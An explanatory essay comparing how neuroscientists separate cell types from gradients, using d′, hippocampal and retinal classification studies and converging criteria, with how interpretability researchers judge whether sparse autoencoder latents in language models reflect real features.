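A clustering algorithm can return the same two groups from three different sets of data. Suppose a botanist measures leaf length on three shrubs, scaled from 0 to 1. On the first shrub, half the leaves are between 0.2 and 0.3 and half are between 0.7 and 0.8, so there are two separate groups. On the second, 40% are between 0.15 and 0.25, 40% are between 0.75 and 0.85, and the remaining 20% are spread evenly across the gap, so intermediate leaves connect the two groups. On the third, every length is equally common, so there is one continuum. If the botanist sets *k*-means to find two groups, it cuts all three sets at 0.5, and the groups average about 0.25 and 0.75 each time.

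The spread within the groups shows the difference that the averages hide. A measure called *d*′ divides the distance between two averages by *s*, the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d' = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{s}$$

The *d*′ is about 17 for the first shrub, 6.5 for the second and 3.5 for the third. Cutting an even continuum in half gives a *d*′ of about 3.5, so a *d*′ is evidence of two kinds of leaf only if it is well above that.

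### Gradients among neurons

*Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* (Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues, 2018) reports both sharp boundaries and gradients among inhibitory neurons in CA1, part of the mouse hippocampus. The team sequenced RNA from 3,663 of these neurons. On a map that places similar cells close together, the neurons formed ten well-separated "continents". The clustering algorithm divided the continents into 49 clusters, many of which blended into their neighbours.

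Such maps can mislead, so they also compared pairs of clusters using all the genes, calculating how much better each cell's gene expression fitted one cluster than the other. For basket cells, which contact the cell bodies of the main excitatory neurons, and axo-axonic cells, which contact the start of the axon, the scores formed two separate humps, with a *d*′ of 7.2. Scores for two clusters of neurons that express the gene *Cck* showed only a slight sign of two humps, with a *d*′ of 3.1. Scores for ivy cells and one kind of neurogliaform cell formed a single hump, with a *d*′ of 1.5. If the scores in each cluster followed a bell curve, a cut halfway between them would misplace about one cell in 6,000 in the first pair, 6% in the second and 23% in the third.

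The shrubs are only a rough comparison, since these scores are not leaf lengths. Still, 3.1 is slightly less than the value the botanist gets by cutting an even continuum in half, and Harris and colleagues interpret that pair as largely continuous. They add that the degree to which two classes are discrete or continuous is itself a continuous variable.

Harris and colleagues' algorithm models a cluster as a set of cells with the same average gene expression plus random noise. Cells along a gradient differ by more than the noise, so the algorithm divides the gradient into several clusters. More precise measurements reduce the noise, so the algorithm can divide the gradient into more clusters. When Harris and colleagues reran the analysis on random subsets of the cells, or with fewer RNA readings per cell, the number of clusters rose roughly in line with the amount of data and showed no sign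 of levelling off. Undiscovered rare types could also cause such a rise, and Harris and colleagues expected to find some. But they concluded that a circuit has no clearly defined number of classes.

Ivy and neurogliaform cells at opposite ends of a gradient still have clearly different gene expression and send their axons to different targets. Lumping them together loses this difference, but splitting them adds a boundary that the cells do not have. Unlike two species in de Queiroz's grey zone, they are not in the process of separating.

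Harris and colleagues found a gradient that ran across separate groups of inhibitory neurons. They gave each cell a single continuous score, chosen to predict the activity of many genes by the same rule in every type. The score was highest in neurons that contact the cell bodies of excitatory neurons, lower in those that contact their outer branches, and lowest in those that contact other inhibitory neurons. The activity of genes for fast firing tended to rise with the score in several unrelated types. A tree of clusters cannot represent this gradient because distant branches share it.

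The same data also supported lumping where the boundary was sharp. One isolated cluster matched three rare cell types that earlier researchers had described separately after testing for different small sets of molecules. Staining of brain tissue was consistent with all three being one type, just as physicians had once given two names to one endocrine disorder.

In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) compared gene expression with firing and shape in the same cells. They used Patch-seq, in which a researcher records a neuron's electrical responses through a fine glass pipette, fills the cell with a stain that later reveals its shape, and draws out its RNA for sequencing. The 1,227 neurons they analysed covered 77 of the 90 transcriptomic types known from a parallel study. Broad families of types mostly had distinct firing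 patterns and shapes, although two excitatory families overlapped electrically. Within a family, neighbouring types often had no clear boundary.

Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, the difference in gene expression correlated with the difference in electrical properties at *r* = 0.60. Either a gradient or discrete types on a family tree would produce this correlation, since closely related species usually resemble each other more than distant ones do. Variation within types is better evidence for a gradient. In one type, the fastest-firing cells were mostly in one part of the gene-expression map. In another, the cells whose voltage rebounded least after an inhibiting current were close to a neighbouring type with a low rebound. If each type were a uniform group with random variation, a cell's position within it would not predict how the cell fires.

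Some types, including chandelier (axo-axonic) cells, did look uniform. Scala and colleagues suggest that the tree of cortical cell types is more like a banana tree, with a few large leaves, than an olive tree, with many small ones. They could not rule out that the recording method, or a cell's exact position in the cortex, caused some of the variation. They also had few cells or none for some types.

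Other brain regions have similar gradients. *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic "Loops"* cites Cembrowski and Menon for the view that transcriptional results tend to support continuous variation within classically defined cell types. *Extensive and spatially variable within-cell-type heterogeneity across the basolateral amygdala* reports that when researchers divided two groups of neurons into six finer ones, the finer groups touched or mixed on the map, and a classifier trained to tell them apart made most of its mistakes on cells near the borders. One would expect this pattern of errors if the borders cut through a gradient.

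### Lasting types and temporary states

A temporary state can look like a separate group or like a gradient. Suppose 1,000 neurons belong to one type, and activity switches on fifty genes whose effect fades over a few hours. If a flash of light activates 300 of the neurons shortly before researchers collect them, those neurons will form a separate group from the rest. If the neurons were active at many different times, the sample will contain every stage of fading and look like a gradient. The same type can therefore produce a high or low *d*′, and researchers can't tell from either value whether the difference will last.

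The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* compares the problem of telling states from types to a children's story in which a minnow and a tadpole take each other for fellow fish until the tadpole grows legs. The essay mentions unpublished research in which clustering picked out neurons in a seizure state. It adds that some changes caused by experience last a long time, so waiting to see whether a difference fades doesn't always show whether it is a state.

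Changing the state deliberately is a better test. *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic "Loops"* describes an experiment in which Chevée and colleagues removed some of the animals' whiskers, altering the input to the part of the cortex that serves those whiskers. Gene expression changed differently in two subtypes of neuron, and also varied among neurons of the same subtype. Researchers who had clustered neurons from only the altered animals could easily have mistaken some of that variation for additional subtypes.

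Harris and colleagues tested whether activity could explain their gradient, using another laboratory's data on mice kept in the dark and then exposed to light. They checked whether the genes that changed with light also varied along the gradient. The correlation was 0.26 in one class of neuron, 0.11 in a second and not significant in a third. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation among genes. The score also tracked the targets of the neurons' axons, which adult neurons are unlikely to change. Activity therefore probably causes only a small part of the gradient.

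A researcher can also describe a cell as having both a type and a state. The Transmitter reports on a method by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues that treats a cell's gene expression as a combination of several programs. They applied it to the visual cortex of mice kept in the dark or exposed to light, and found programs of activity-regulated genes both within and across cell types. In this model, a recently active neuron keeps the program of its type and adds another, so it can stay in the same cluster. A sparse autoencoder similarly reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of features. The gene-program method still requires researchers to choose how many programs to look for.

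### Describing a gradient without cutting it

With fuzzy clustering, a cell can belong partly to several groups. Each group has a model member, or archetype, and each cell has a degree of membership in every group, with the degrees adding up to 1. In the common algorithm called fuzzy *c*-means, the membership of cell *i* in group α is

$$m_{i\alpha} = \frac{1}{\sum_{\beta} \left(d_{i\alpha}/d_{i\beta}\right)^{2/(\mu-1)}}$$

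Here *d* is the distance from the cell to an archetype, and μ is a setting that controls how fuzzy the groups are. Suppose there are two archetypes and a cell is twice as far from the second as from the first. The cell belongs 80% to the first group when μ = 2 and 98% when μ = 1.349, although the cell has not changed.

The value 1.349 comes from a 2013 paper by Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues. *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types* applied the method to 200 neurons from rat cortex, with 43 measured properties each. The researchers allowed up to 20 groups, but some merged, and the number left depended on the fuzziness, μ. They therefore set the resolution by choosing μ instead of the number of groups. As they lowered μ, excitatory neurons separated first, then fast-spiking inhibitory ones, then others. More than eight groups appeared only within very narrow ranges of μ, so they chose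 a value that gave as many groups as possible without such fine tuning.

The method identified "edge cells" with properties of several archetypes. Ordinary clustering would have forced each of these cells into a single group. But 33 of the 200 neurons fell into a leftover group of highly atypical cells that the researchers called "UFO". Memberships can also hide how unusual a cell is, because a cell equally far from two archetypes gets 50% membership in each, whether it lies between them or far from both.

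In *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (2020), Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues recommended defining types by probability and arranging them in a hierarchy. Some types would have hard boundaries and others soft ones. Each new cell would have a probability of belonging to each type, and researchers could update the types as data accumulated. They observed that spatial gradients "fuel debates between lumpers and splitters", and hoped to turn these debates into questions about which level of the hierarchy to use.

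An intermediate probability of belonging to a type can mean that a cell lies between two types, or that nobody has measured it well enough to say which one it belongs to. A standard probability model also handles true intermediates badly when it uses many genes. Suppose two types differ in 400 independent genes, by half a standard deviation in each. For a cell exactly halfway between them, noise alone will give one type or the other a probability above 95% about three times in four. Another measurement of the same cell might lead the model to assign it just as confidently to the other type.

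Researchers can avoid this problem by naming a neuron's family and then giving its position along one or more gradients within it. Scala and colleagues found that one family of excitatory neurons, usually divided by layer, varied continuously in gene expression and depth, so depth describes these cells better than layer does. *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons* notes that cluster analysis had divided inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex into 60 fine subtypes, but that a neuron's position along a continuum can also predict its electrical properties.

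Coordinates are less convenient than types. With genetic tools, it is much easier to mark "cells that express *Pvalb*" than "cells at 0.6 on the second axis". Two laboratories can compare coordinates only if they use the same genes and the same reference data. Researchers still have to choose how many axes to use and where one family's coordinates end and another's begin. For a broad family with clear gaps around it, a name is simpler and loses little information.

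### Days and counts on curved surfaces

Language models represent some properties with positions on a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Interpretability researchers call such a shape a manifold. For days of the week, a circle is a natural shape because Sunday comes just before Monday. Number the days *n* = 0 to 6 and place each at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

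The circle takes up two dimensions of the activation, and the angle around it gives the day of the week. Representing the days along a single direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. A running count, such as the number of words so far in a sentence, does not cycle, so it can follow an open curve.

Representing counts along a curve in several dimensions helps the network because later layers compute weighted sums of activations. If the counts from 1 to 50 lay on a straight line, only 1 and 50 could give the largest sum. On a suitable curve, each count gives the largest sum for some choice of weights, so a later layer can detect 23, for example, with one weighted sum and a threshold.

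Engels and colleagues described the circle of weekdays in 2024. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found it again in Meta's open model Llama 3.1-8B. They wrote sentence templates in which only one property varied, such as the day, the temperature or a colour, and looked at the activations in layer 19. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness changing up and down it. Nearby points had similar meanings. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which open-ended numbers followed a line.

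They also tested whether the model uses these shapes. When they moved an activation in small steps from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. The model therefore treats the surface as continuous, even though the days on it are separate values and texts seldom refer to anything between them.

### How an autoencoder tiles a curve

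A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle exactly with only three latents, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every point then lies between two of them, and a weighted sum of those two reproduces it. But the sparsity penalty favours using more latents. If *N* latents have evenly spaced directions and the points fill the circle evenly, an idealised autoencoder that activates the two nearest latents needs an average total strength of

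$$\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N}$$

This total is 1.65 for three latents, 1.07 for seven and 1.02 for fourteen. Reconstruction is perfect in each case, so adding latents only lowers the penalty. The total keeps falling towards 1, its limit when every half-line has its own latent.

Each latent in such a dictionary is active on a short arc. A researcher who reads the passages that activate it most will see examples from the middle of the arc, and may give it a label such as "early afternoon". The edges of the arc are arbitrary, because turning all seven directions by ten degrees would move every edge without changing the penalty or the reconstruction. Another training run could therefore produce different arcs that were just as good.

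Weekdays are an exception because they have only seven values. If seven latents each point at one day, the total strength needed is exactly 1, and adding more latents can't reduce it. Rotating the seven latents by ten degrees would raise the penalty. The boundaries between latents fall in the gaps between days, and a latent labelled "Wednesday" matches a real group even though the days lie on a circle.

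Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" for cases where a small, fixed set of latents covers a whole shape, and "tiling" for cases where different latents cover different parts of it. One form of tiling is what they call shattering, in which the latents hardly overlap. Another is dilution, in which many partly redundant latents are active at once. In a simulation with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the result depended on how many latents could be active on each input. With very few, the shapes shattered. With about four, small sets of latents captured the same shapes, and with more, the shapes became diluted.

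They then trained five autoencoder designs, including nested ones, on Llama's activations and kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction of a shape kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For days of the week, latents responded selectively to individual days. For calendar years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. The latents therefore grouped the years in two overlapping ways.

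A label for one latent can miss what the group represents together. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why changing one latent often affects a model unreliably, since the change pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Tiling would also make some latents differ between training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that latents that fail to recur still lie in regions of the activation space that do recur.

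### Telling tiles from subtypes

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the tiles by studying which latents are active together. Let *s* be 1 for an active latent and −1 for an inactive one. They fitted the model

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The *h* terms account for how often each latent is active. *J* measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or separately, after accounting for all the others. Latents that capture a shape together should have positive *J* values, and tiles that hardly overlap should have negative ones. In a test with nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, *J* sorted them correctly, whereas the similarity of their directions did not. The method also found a group of latents for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurement, which the researchers had not been looking for.

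The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern. The method also can't distinguish a tiled continuum from real subtypes. Latents for "mammal" and "fish" would exclude each other, as latents for neighbouring temperatures do, because a text about mammals is usually not about fish.

A gap in the activations would be more informative. To look for one, a researcher can take two latents that respond to neighbouring temperatures and write texts that evenly cover the whole range between them. Half the texts are used to find the line joining the centres of the two groups, and the activations for the other half are then measured along that line. Two subtypes should produce two humps with a dip between them, whereas a tiled continuum should produce no dip. The researcher should use the original activations, because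 the latents' own thresholds create edges, and should not sort the second half by latent before looking for the dip. If the texts are sorted this way, *d*′ must exceed about 3.5 for an even spread, or 2.6 for a bell curve, to suggest two subtypes.

The next step is to move an activation halfway between the two centres and see how the model continues the text. A smooth change in output is weak evidence of a continuum, because a network's output probabilities change smoothly even between unrelated categories. The output at the midpoint is more useful. Halfway between "cold" and "hot", a model with a continuous scale should favour "lukewarm", while a model with two separate categories should split its probability between "cold" and "hot".

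Both steps can give the wrong answer. Texts that leave out part of a range will create a false gap, and noise can fill a real one. On a strongly curved shape, the straight line between two distant groups may cross empty space even though a chain of intermediates connects them around the bend. The test therefore works best on close neighbours. *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types* follows the main path of variation between two clusters and fits an S-shaped curve to each gene's activity along it. A gentle slope suggests gradual change, and a steep one suggests a switch. But like *d*′, the slope has no natural cutoff between the two.

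Neurons that show no gap in one kind of measurement may still show one in another. *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* describes neurons that seem uniform in their electrical properties but have three distinct patterns of axon. Two latents could likewise lie on an unbroken gradient in one layer's activations while later layers respond to them quite differently.

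## When different kinds of evidence agree on a boundary

If light responses, shape and gene expression all divide the same neurons in the same way, the division is probably not a product of any one method. The argument has three premises:

1. Each kind of evidence could have put the boundary somewhere else, or shown no boundary at all.
2. The kinds of evidence go wrong for different reasons.
3. They nevertheless put the same individuals on the same sides of the boundary.

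Kinds of evidence that meet these conditions are converging criteria. Suppose a method finds a real boundary 80% of the time, and draws one where none exists 10% of the time. When it finds a boundary, the odds that the boundary is real go up by a factor of 8. If two such methods, A and B, make their mistakes independently and both find the boundary, the factor is

$$\frac{P(A,B \mid \text{real})}{P(A,B \mid \text{not real})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 64$$

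If B simply repeats whatever A finds, the factor stays at 8, and B's agreement adds nothing.

Different kinds of evidence for a boundary need to have independent errors, but the properties they measure can be causally connected. Genes help determine a neuron's shape, and its shape affects how it responds to light. This connection doesn't weaken the evidence, because a common cause is what would make the neurons a natural category. Agreement between shape and light response would be weak evidence if researchers had used shape to correct the classification by light response. Agreement also means less if someone tries ten criteria and reports only the three that match.

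Two criteria can agree on some boundaries even when one draws finer distinctions than the other. Bipolar cells carry signals from the eye's light receptors to its output neurons, and anatomists had long sorted them by shape and connections. *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification* describes how Shekhar and colleagues clustered 25,000 of these cells by gene expression and found 15 types, which reproduced the classical groups and subdivided them further. Only gene expression supports the new subdivisions until someone checks them another way.

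### Ganglion cells in the mouse retina

Retinal ganglion cells, which carry all of the eye's output to the brain, are the best test of the argument because a piece of retina still responds to light in a dish and biologists know the shapes of its neurons unusually well. Each type is also spread fairly evenly across the retina and covers the whole image. Researchers can therefore test a group they formed from other evidence by checking whether its cells are spread this way.

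Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, classified cells by their responses to light. They loaded 11,210 cells with a dye that changes brightness when a cell is active, then showed them flickering light, moving bars, random patterns and changes of colour. Clustering gave 32 groups of ganglion cells and 14 groups of another kind of neuron. For each group they calculated a coverage factor, the average number of the group's cells that respond to light at any one point. The average across groups was about 2, but one group had a coverage factor of 7.7. Its cells respond most strongly to motion in one direction, and biologists already knew of four types of such cells, each with a different direction. Four types with a coverage factor of about 1.9 each would explain the total. Because several groups looked like mixtures, Baden and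 colleagues estimated that there were probably as many as 40 types.

They also tested one split with evidence they had not used to make it. They had used size to separate some alpha cells, which have large bodies, from smaller cells with very similar light responses. An antibody stain then marked the large cells consistently but not the small ones.

Bae, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology*, classified retinal ganglion cells by shape. Nearly 30,000 online volunteers helped trace the cells through electron microscope images of a single patch of retina. The researchers sorted 381 of the cells into 47 clusters, mainly by the depth at which their dendrites (the branches that receive signals) spread out. They had recorded light responses for many of the cells but did not use them to form the clusters.

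To check the clusters, Bae and colleagues added up the dendrites of all the cells in each cluster and measured how evenly they filled the patch. They compared the result with 10,000 random rearrangements of the same cells. In 24 clusters, the real arrangement was more even than 99% of the random ones. A mixture of two evenly spread types would also be even, so they required a normal coverage factor as well. The clusters that passed both tests, together with types that other researchers had already established, made 33 validated clusters. Many of the clusters that failed had few cells, so failing is weak evidence against them.

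Gene expression gave a similar number of types. Tran, Shekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Single-Cell Profiles of Retinal Ganglion Cells Differing in Resilience to Injury*, sequenced RNA from 35,699 ganglion cells and found 45 clusters. One cluster contained two types that biologists already knew, which prefer opposite directions of motion. Tran and colleagues split it using two genes and reported 46 types, so the 46th came partly from earlier knowledge.

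The three criteria go wrong for different reasons. Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, found that light responses varied substantially from one retina to another. In the shape data, the edges of the patch cut off the dendrites of large cells. In the gene data, about three hours passed between removing the eye and capturing the RNA, long enough for cells to switch on new genes. Tran and colleagues repeated the analysis with a drug that stops cells from making new RNA, and found the same types and marker genes. The errors from cut-off dendrites and from the three-hour delay are unlikely to produce the same false boundary.

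### From similar counts to matched cells

Similar counts do not satisfy the third premise, because different criteria can produce the same number of groups with different boundaries. If you deal a shuffled pack of cards into four piles, there are as many piles as suits, but you can't tell a card's suit from its pile. To find out whether the boundaries match, researchers have to measure the same cells in more than one way.

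Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, recorded 1,859 ganglion cells one at a time. They centred spots of light of different sizes on the part of the image each cell responded to, and sorted the cells by hand into 42 types. They then obtained usable images of the shapes of 136 cells and RNA sequences from 103, and used these to match their types to the shape and gene clusters.

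| Survey | Evidence | Ganglion cells | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baden and colleagues | light responses | 5,024 | 32, probably up to 40 types |
| Bae and colleagues | shape | 381 | 47 |
| Tran and colleagues | gene expression | 35,699 | 45, later 46 |
| Goetz and colleagues | light responses, matched to shape and gene expression | 1,859 | 42 |

Of the 32 types with at least two imaged cells, 30 had cells whose shapes were more alike than those of an average pair of ganglion cells. That standard is easy to meet, but ten of the types were more than ten times as compact as the average. Tran and colleagues had suggested that a cluster called C10 might consist of cells that respond both when light goes on and when it goes off, but the recorded cells that matched C10 responded only when light went on.

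The criteria also disagree on C10. Its cells are one type by gene expression but three by light response, each with a different preferred direction. Another group, 2aw, is one cluster by shape but two types by light response, and it matched two gene clusters. Bae and colleagues had already suspected it was a mixture, because its coverage factor was so high.

The most surprising mismatch is type 25, which Bae and colleagues identified by shape. It makes up 5.8% of ganglion cells and its dendrites cover the patch evenly, but Goetz and colleagues could not find it in thousands of recordings. They think it does not respond to the spots of light they used. If so, their test could not have detected the type, and the boundary based on shape could still be real. Failure to find a boundary by one criterion is therefore evidence against the boundary only if that criterion could have detected it.

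The matching was less independent than it appears in the table. Goetz and colleagues revised their types as they learned more, and they named several after the shape clusters. They split one type into two using both light responses and shape, so the later agreement between those two criteria is not a new test of that split. They also had no automatic method to check their matches to the shape clusters. The RNA matches are better evidence because the researchers classified those cells by their light responses before sequencing them.

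When different kinds of evidence agree, one can help predict another. Tran and colleagues had grouped cells by gene activity and found nine clusters in which the gene *Tusc5* was active. Goetz and colleagues matched six of these clusters to types with known light responses. All six responded briefly to light, responded much less when the light also covered the surrounding area, and had dendrites in the middle of the same layer. Biologists already suspected that many of these cells had similar dendrites, but *Tusc5* also predicted how they respond to light.

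The different kinds of evidence agreed on the types but not on how similar the types are to one another. Goetz and colleagues took each type's nearest neighbours by light response and checked whether they were also its neighbours by shape or gene expression. For many types, the overlap was about what random shuffling would produce. They had compressed each kind of evidence to two dimensions for this comparison, which may have hidden some of the agreement. But if the result holds, a biologist can rely on a retinal type without knowing which other types are most like it.

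### Where cortical neurons fail to match

The Transmitter's *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution* says that the criteria agree very well in the retina but that questions remain about other brain regions. They agree less well for inhibitory neurons in the cortex. Scala and colleagues measured motor-cortex cells in three ways and found that the criteria mostly agreed on broad families but not on finer divisions, where often only gene expression separated neighbouring types.

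In the cortex, differences in gene expression and in electrical properties were correlated within a family, so the two criteria roughly agreed on which types were similar, although they often did not agree on a boundary. In the retina, by contrast, the criteria often agreed on boundaries but not on which types were similar. This contrast is only suggestive because the two studies measured similarity differently. Still, two kinds of evidence can be correlated without agreeing on a boundary. If two properties vary together along a gradient, a researcher who divides the gradient in half by one property will find that the halves also differ in the other.

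Measuring more properties of the same cell does not remove every shared error either. If drawing fluid into the recording pipette damages a cell, the damage may affect both its firing and the RNA collected from it. Separate experiments on separate cells avoid this problem, but researchers then have to match the groups, as in the retina, so the best evidence comes from using both approaches.

### Whether all criteria must agree

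Taxonomists who combine DNA with form, behaviour and ecology call their approach integrative taxonomy. When these criteria conflict, they have two main rules: a strict one, under which they accept a species only if all the criteria support it, and a permissive one, under which strong support from any one criterion is enough. In de Queiroz's account of speciation, lineages acquire their differences at different times, so a young species may have only one of them so far, which helps explain the appeal of the permissive rule.

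The choice of rule changes both kinds of error. Suppose there are four criteria with the same error rates as before, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | False boundaries accepted | Real boundaries found |
|---|---|---|
| Any one criterion is enough | 34% | 99.8% |
| At least two must agree | 5% | 97% |
| All four must agree | 0.01% | 41% |

The strict rule almost never accepts a false boundary, but it misses most of the real ones, and adding a fifth criterion would make it miss more. The permissive rule has the opposite problem, since each added criterion is another chance to split something by mistake. Requiring two criteria works much better than either rule in this example, but only because the criteria make mistakes independently. If they share their mistakes, requiring both is no safer than using one.

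The number of giraffe species can depend on the rule a taxonomist uses. In the study of giraffe DNA described earlier, the program BPP gave a probability of 1 to a division into five groups, and another program also favoured five. A taxonomist who accepts either result alone can recognise five species. But only two of the five groups had fixed mutations of their own in the nuclear DNA. If the taxonomist also requires such mutations, only those two qualify separately. Grouping the other three together gives a total of three species, the number a third program supported.

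Neither count has the support of converging criteria in the full sense, because all of the evidence comes from DNA and several of the results come from models that make similar assumptions about how populations separate. If the sampled animals or the chosen stretches of DNA are misleading, every program could give the wrong result. Sukumaran and Knowles therefore advised biologists to add evidence from form, ecology or behaviour instead of running another program on the same sequences.

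The list of retinal cell types would also depend on the rule. The strict rule would merge the three types in C10, because gene expression does not separate them, and drop type 25, because nobody has matched it to a light response. A biologist who studies how mice see movement would be right to keep the three types apart. The strict rule better suits someone who needs boundaries that will rarely turn out to be false.

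### Four criteria for a feature

Interpretability researchers could also ask for more than one kind of evidence before they treat a latent as standing for a feature. They have at least four to choose from:

- **Activating inputs:** the passages on which the latent is active.
- **Effects:** what the model does differently when someone strengthens the latent or sets it to zero.
- **Connections:** which earlier parts of the network contribute to the latent's direction, and which later parts use it.
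- **Label score:** how well someone who has only the label can predict where the latent is active.

These look like four independent witnesses, much as light response, shape and gene expression do. But each pair shares something:

| Pair | What the two share | How they could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Activating inputs and label score | both depend on the same activity | the label fails on new passages |
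| Activating inputs and effects | the same latent | the latent is active on one thing but changes another |
| Activating inputs and connections | the same trained dictionary | later parts of the network ignore a latent with a clear theme |
| Effects and connections | the latent's direction and the network's weights | later layers cancel a direct connection |
| Effects and label score | the next words on the dashboard, if the labeller saw them | the effect does not fit the label |
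| Connections and label score | the same next words | the latent connects to parts with an unrelated function |

Activating inputs and label scores are the least independent pair, because the label comes from the activating passages and the score measures how well the label predicts activity. Scoring the label on new passages prevents the circular test described earlier, but both criteria still measure only when the latent is active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* likewise says that a label that predicts activity on new text distinguishes active from inactive contexts but does not confirm that the latent has any causal role.

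A latent's effects and its connections can also be nearly the same evidence. The model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of the final activation, using that word's output weights. For a latent in the last layer, a researcher can multiply its direction by those weights to work out which words it makes more likely. Strengthening the latent and watching the output will give almost the same answer, because the model does the same multiplication. Strengthening a latent in an early layer is a better test of what its connections suggest, because the change passes through many more steps before it reaches the output.

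The inputs that activate a latent and the effects of strengthening it are more independent, because the latent's encoder weights and its direction are separate. Training links the two but does not make them identical. The effects also depend on later parts of the language model, which played no part in training the autoencoder. If a latent is active on base64 text, and strengthening it makes the model write base64 text, the second fact is therefore additional evidence.

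An intervention experiment provides evidence about the effect of that intervention on the prompts tested. *Causality is Key* uses refusal as an example. Suppose certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. They may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may represent something else that causes both. Changing the activations can distinguish these possibilities. But even if the change produces refusals on the tested prompts, other mechanisms may also cause refusal, and the same change may not work on new kinds of prompt.

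All four criteria also share a weakness that the retinal criteria lack, because they all depend on the same dictionary. A mistake in sorting ganglion cells by shape does not change their genes. But if an autoencoder splits a feature in the wrong place, the researcher examines the activating inputs, effects, connections and label of the wrongly split latent, and each may be clear. The "blue square" latent would be active on blue squares, make the model more likely to mention them, and have an accurate label, even if the network represented colour and shape separately.

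Researchers can reduce this dependence by finding the boundary without the dictionary. They can write some texts that have the property and some that lack it, then train a probe on the original activations, as Chanin and colleagues did for words that start with S. The property has to vary independently of other properties in the texts. For example, *Causality is Key* notes that no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. If base64 is the only text in a collection that contains long strings without spaces, a latent for such strings will meet all four criteria for a base64 latent. Adding other long strings without spaces to the test would expose the mistake.

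### Labels for an untrained network

In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested how informative plausible labels are by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Gerasimov and colleagues recount that automatic labelling still produced plausible explanations for the autoencoders' latents. *Causality is Key* cites the same work as evidence that label scores can be high even on random structure.

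Even an untrained network turns each token into a list of numbers, and normally uses different numbers for different tokens. An autoencoder can therefore have a latent that is active only on the word "the". The label "the word 'the'" would be correct and would predict the latent's activity very well, but the regularity comes from the text and how the network receives it, not from anything the network learned.

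In this control, Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoder but not the language model. Shi and colleagues describe the case where the language model was trained but the autoencoder hardly was, so its directions were nearly random. Together, the two controls show that scores can be good even if the autoencoder is barely trained or the language model is untrained.

The result weakens label scores as evidence, but it does not show that trained networks lack features. If labels score 0.80 on average for a trained network and 0.74 for an untrained one, the researcher should look at the difference of 0.06. Even this comparison can underrate some latents. For example, a trained network has to represent the word "the", so a latent for "the" could correspond to something the network uses and still score no better than its counterpart in the untrained network.

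A latent's effects should distinguish a trained network from an untrained one better than its activating inputs do. Strengthening a latent in an untrained network will change the output, as almost any change would. But the later layers are random too, so there is no reason to expect a latent that is active on base64 to make base64 characters more likely. A match between activating inputs and effects would be hard to explain without learning, which is the main advantage of using criteria that can fail separately. Researchers can check whether effects do distinguish the networks by running the same intervention on both.

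In later work, Gerasimov and colleagues say that the finding is a reason to use random models as controls, and their results suggest that label scores still carry some information in a trained model. They compared latents in GPT-2 that reappeared in nearly every training run with latents that reappeared in almost none. The recurring latents had higher label scores, and 4.5 times as many of them had a perfect score. The two groups also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for non-recurring latents and 11.3% of those for recurring ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for non-recurring latents and 32.0% of those for recurring ones.

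### When the criteria agree and when they don't

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured effects, so their study tests whether several criteria agree. They removed groups of latents from the reconstruction and gave the result to the language model in place of its original activation. Because non-recurring latents are active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as recurring ones. Removing the recurring latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Recurring latents therefore tend to have better labels and larger effects.

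This agreement is encouraging but less impressive than the match between a ganglion cell's genes and its light responses. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct accurately, so any training run is likely to find a direction that greatly reduces the error. Removing that direction also damages the reconstruction more, which usually makes predictions worse. Recurrence and effects may therefore agree largely because both depend on how much a latent contributes to the reconstruction. The agreement is also between averages for two large groups of latents, so it does not show that the criteria would give the same boundary around base64.

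Different criteria have disagreed about what an individual latent represents. The inputs that activated Chanin and colleagues' latent for "short" suggested that it stood for one word, but its effects indicated that it also carried part of a much broader feature. A similar problem can arise without an autoencoder. *Causality is Key* cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues in which a probe could read a property accurately from a model's activations, but pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

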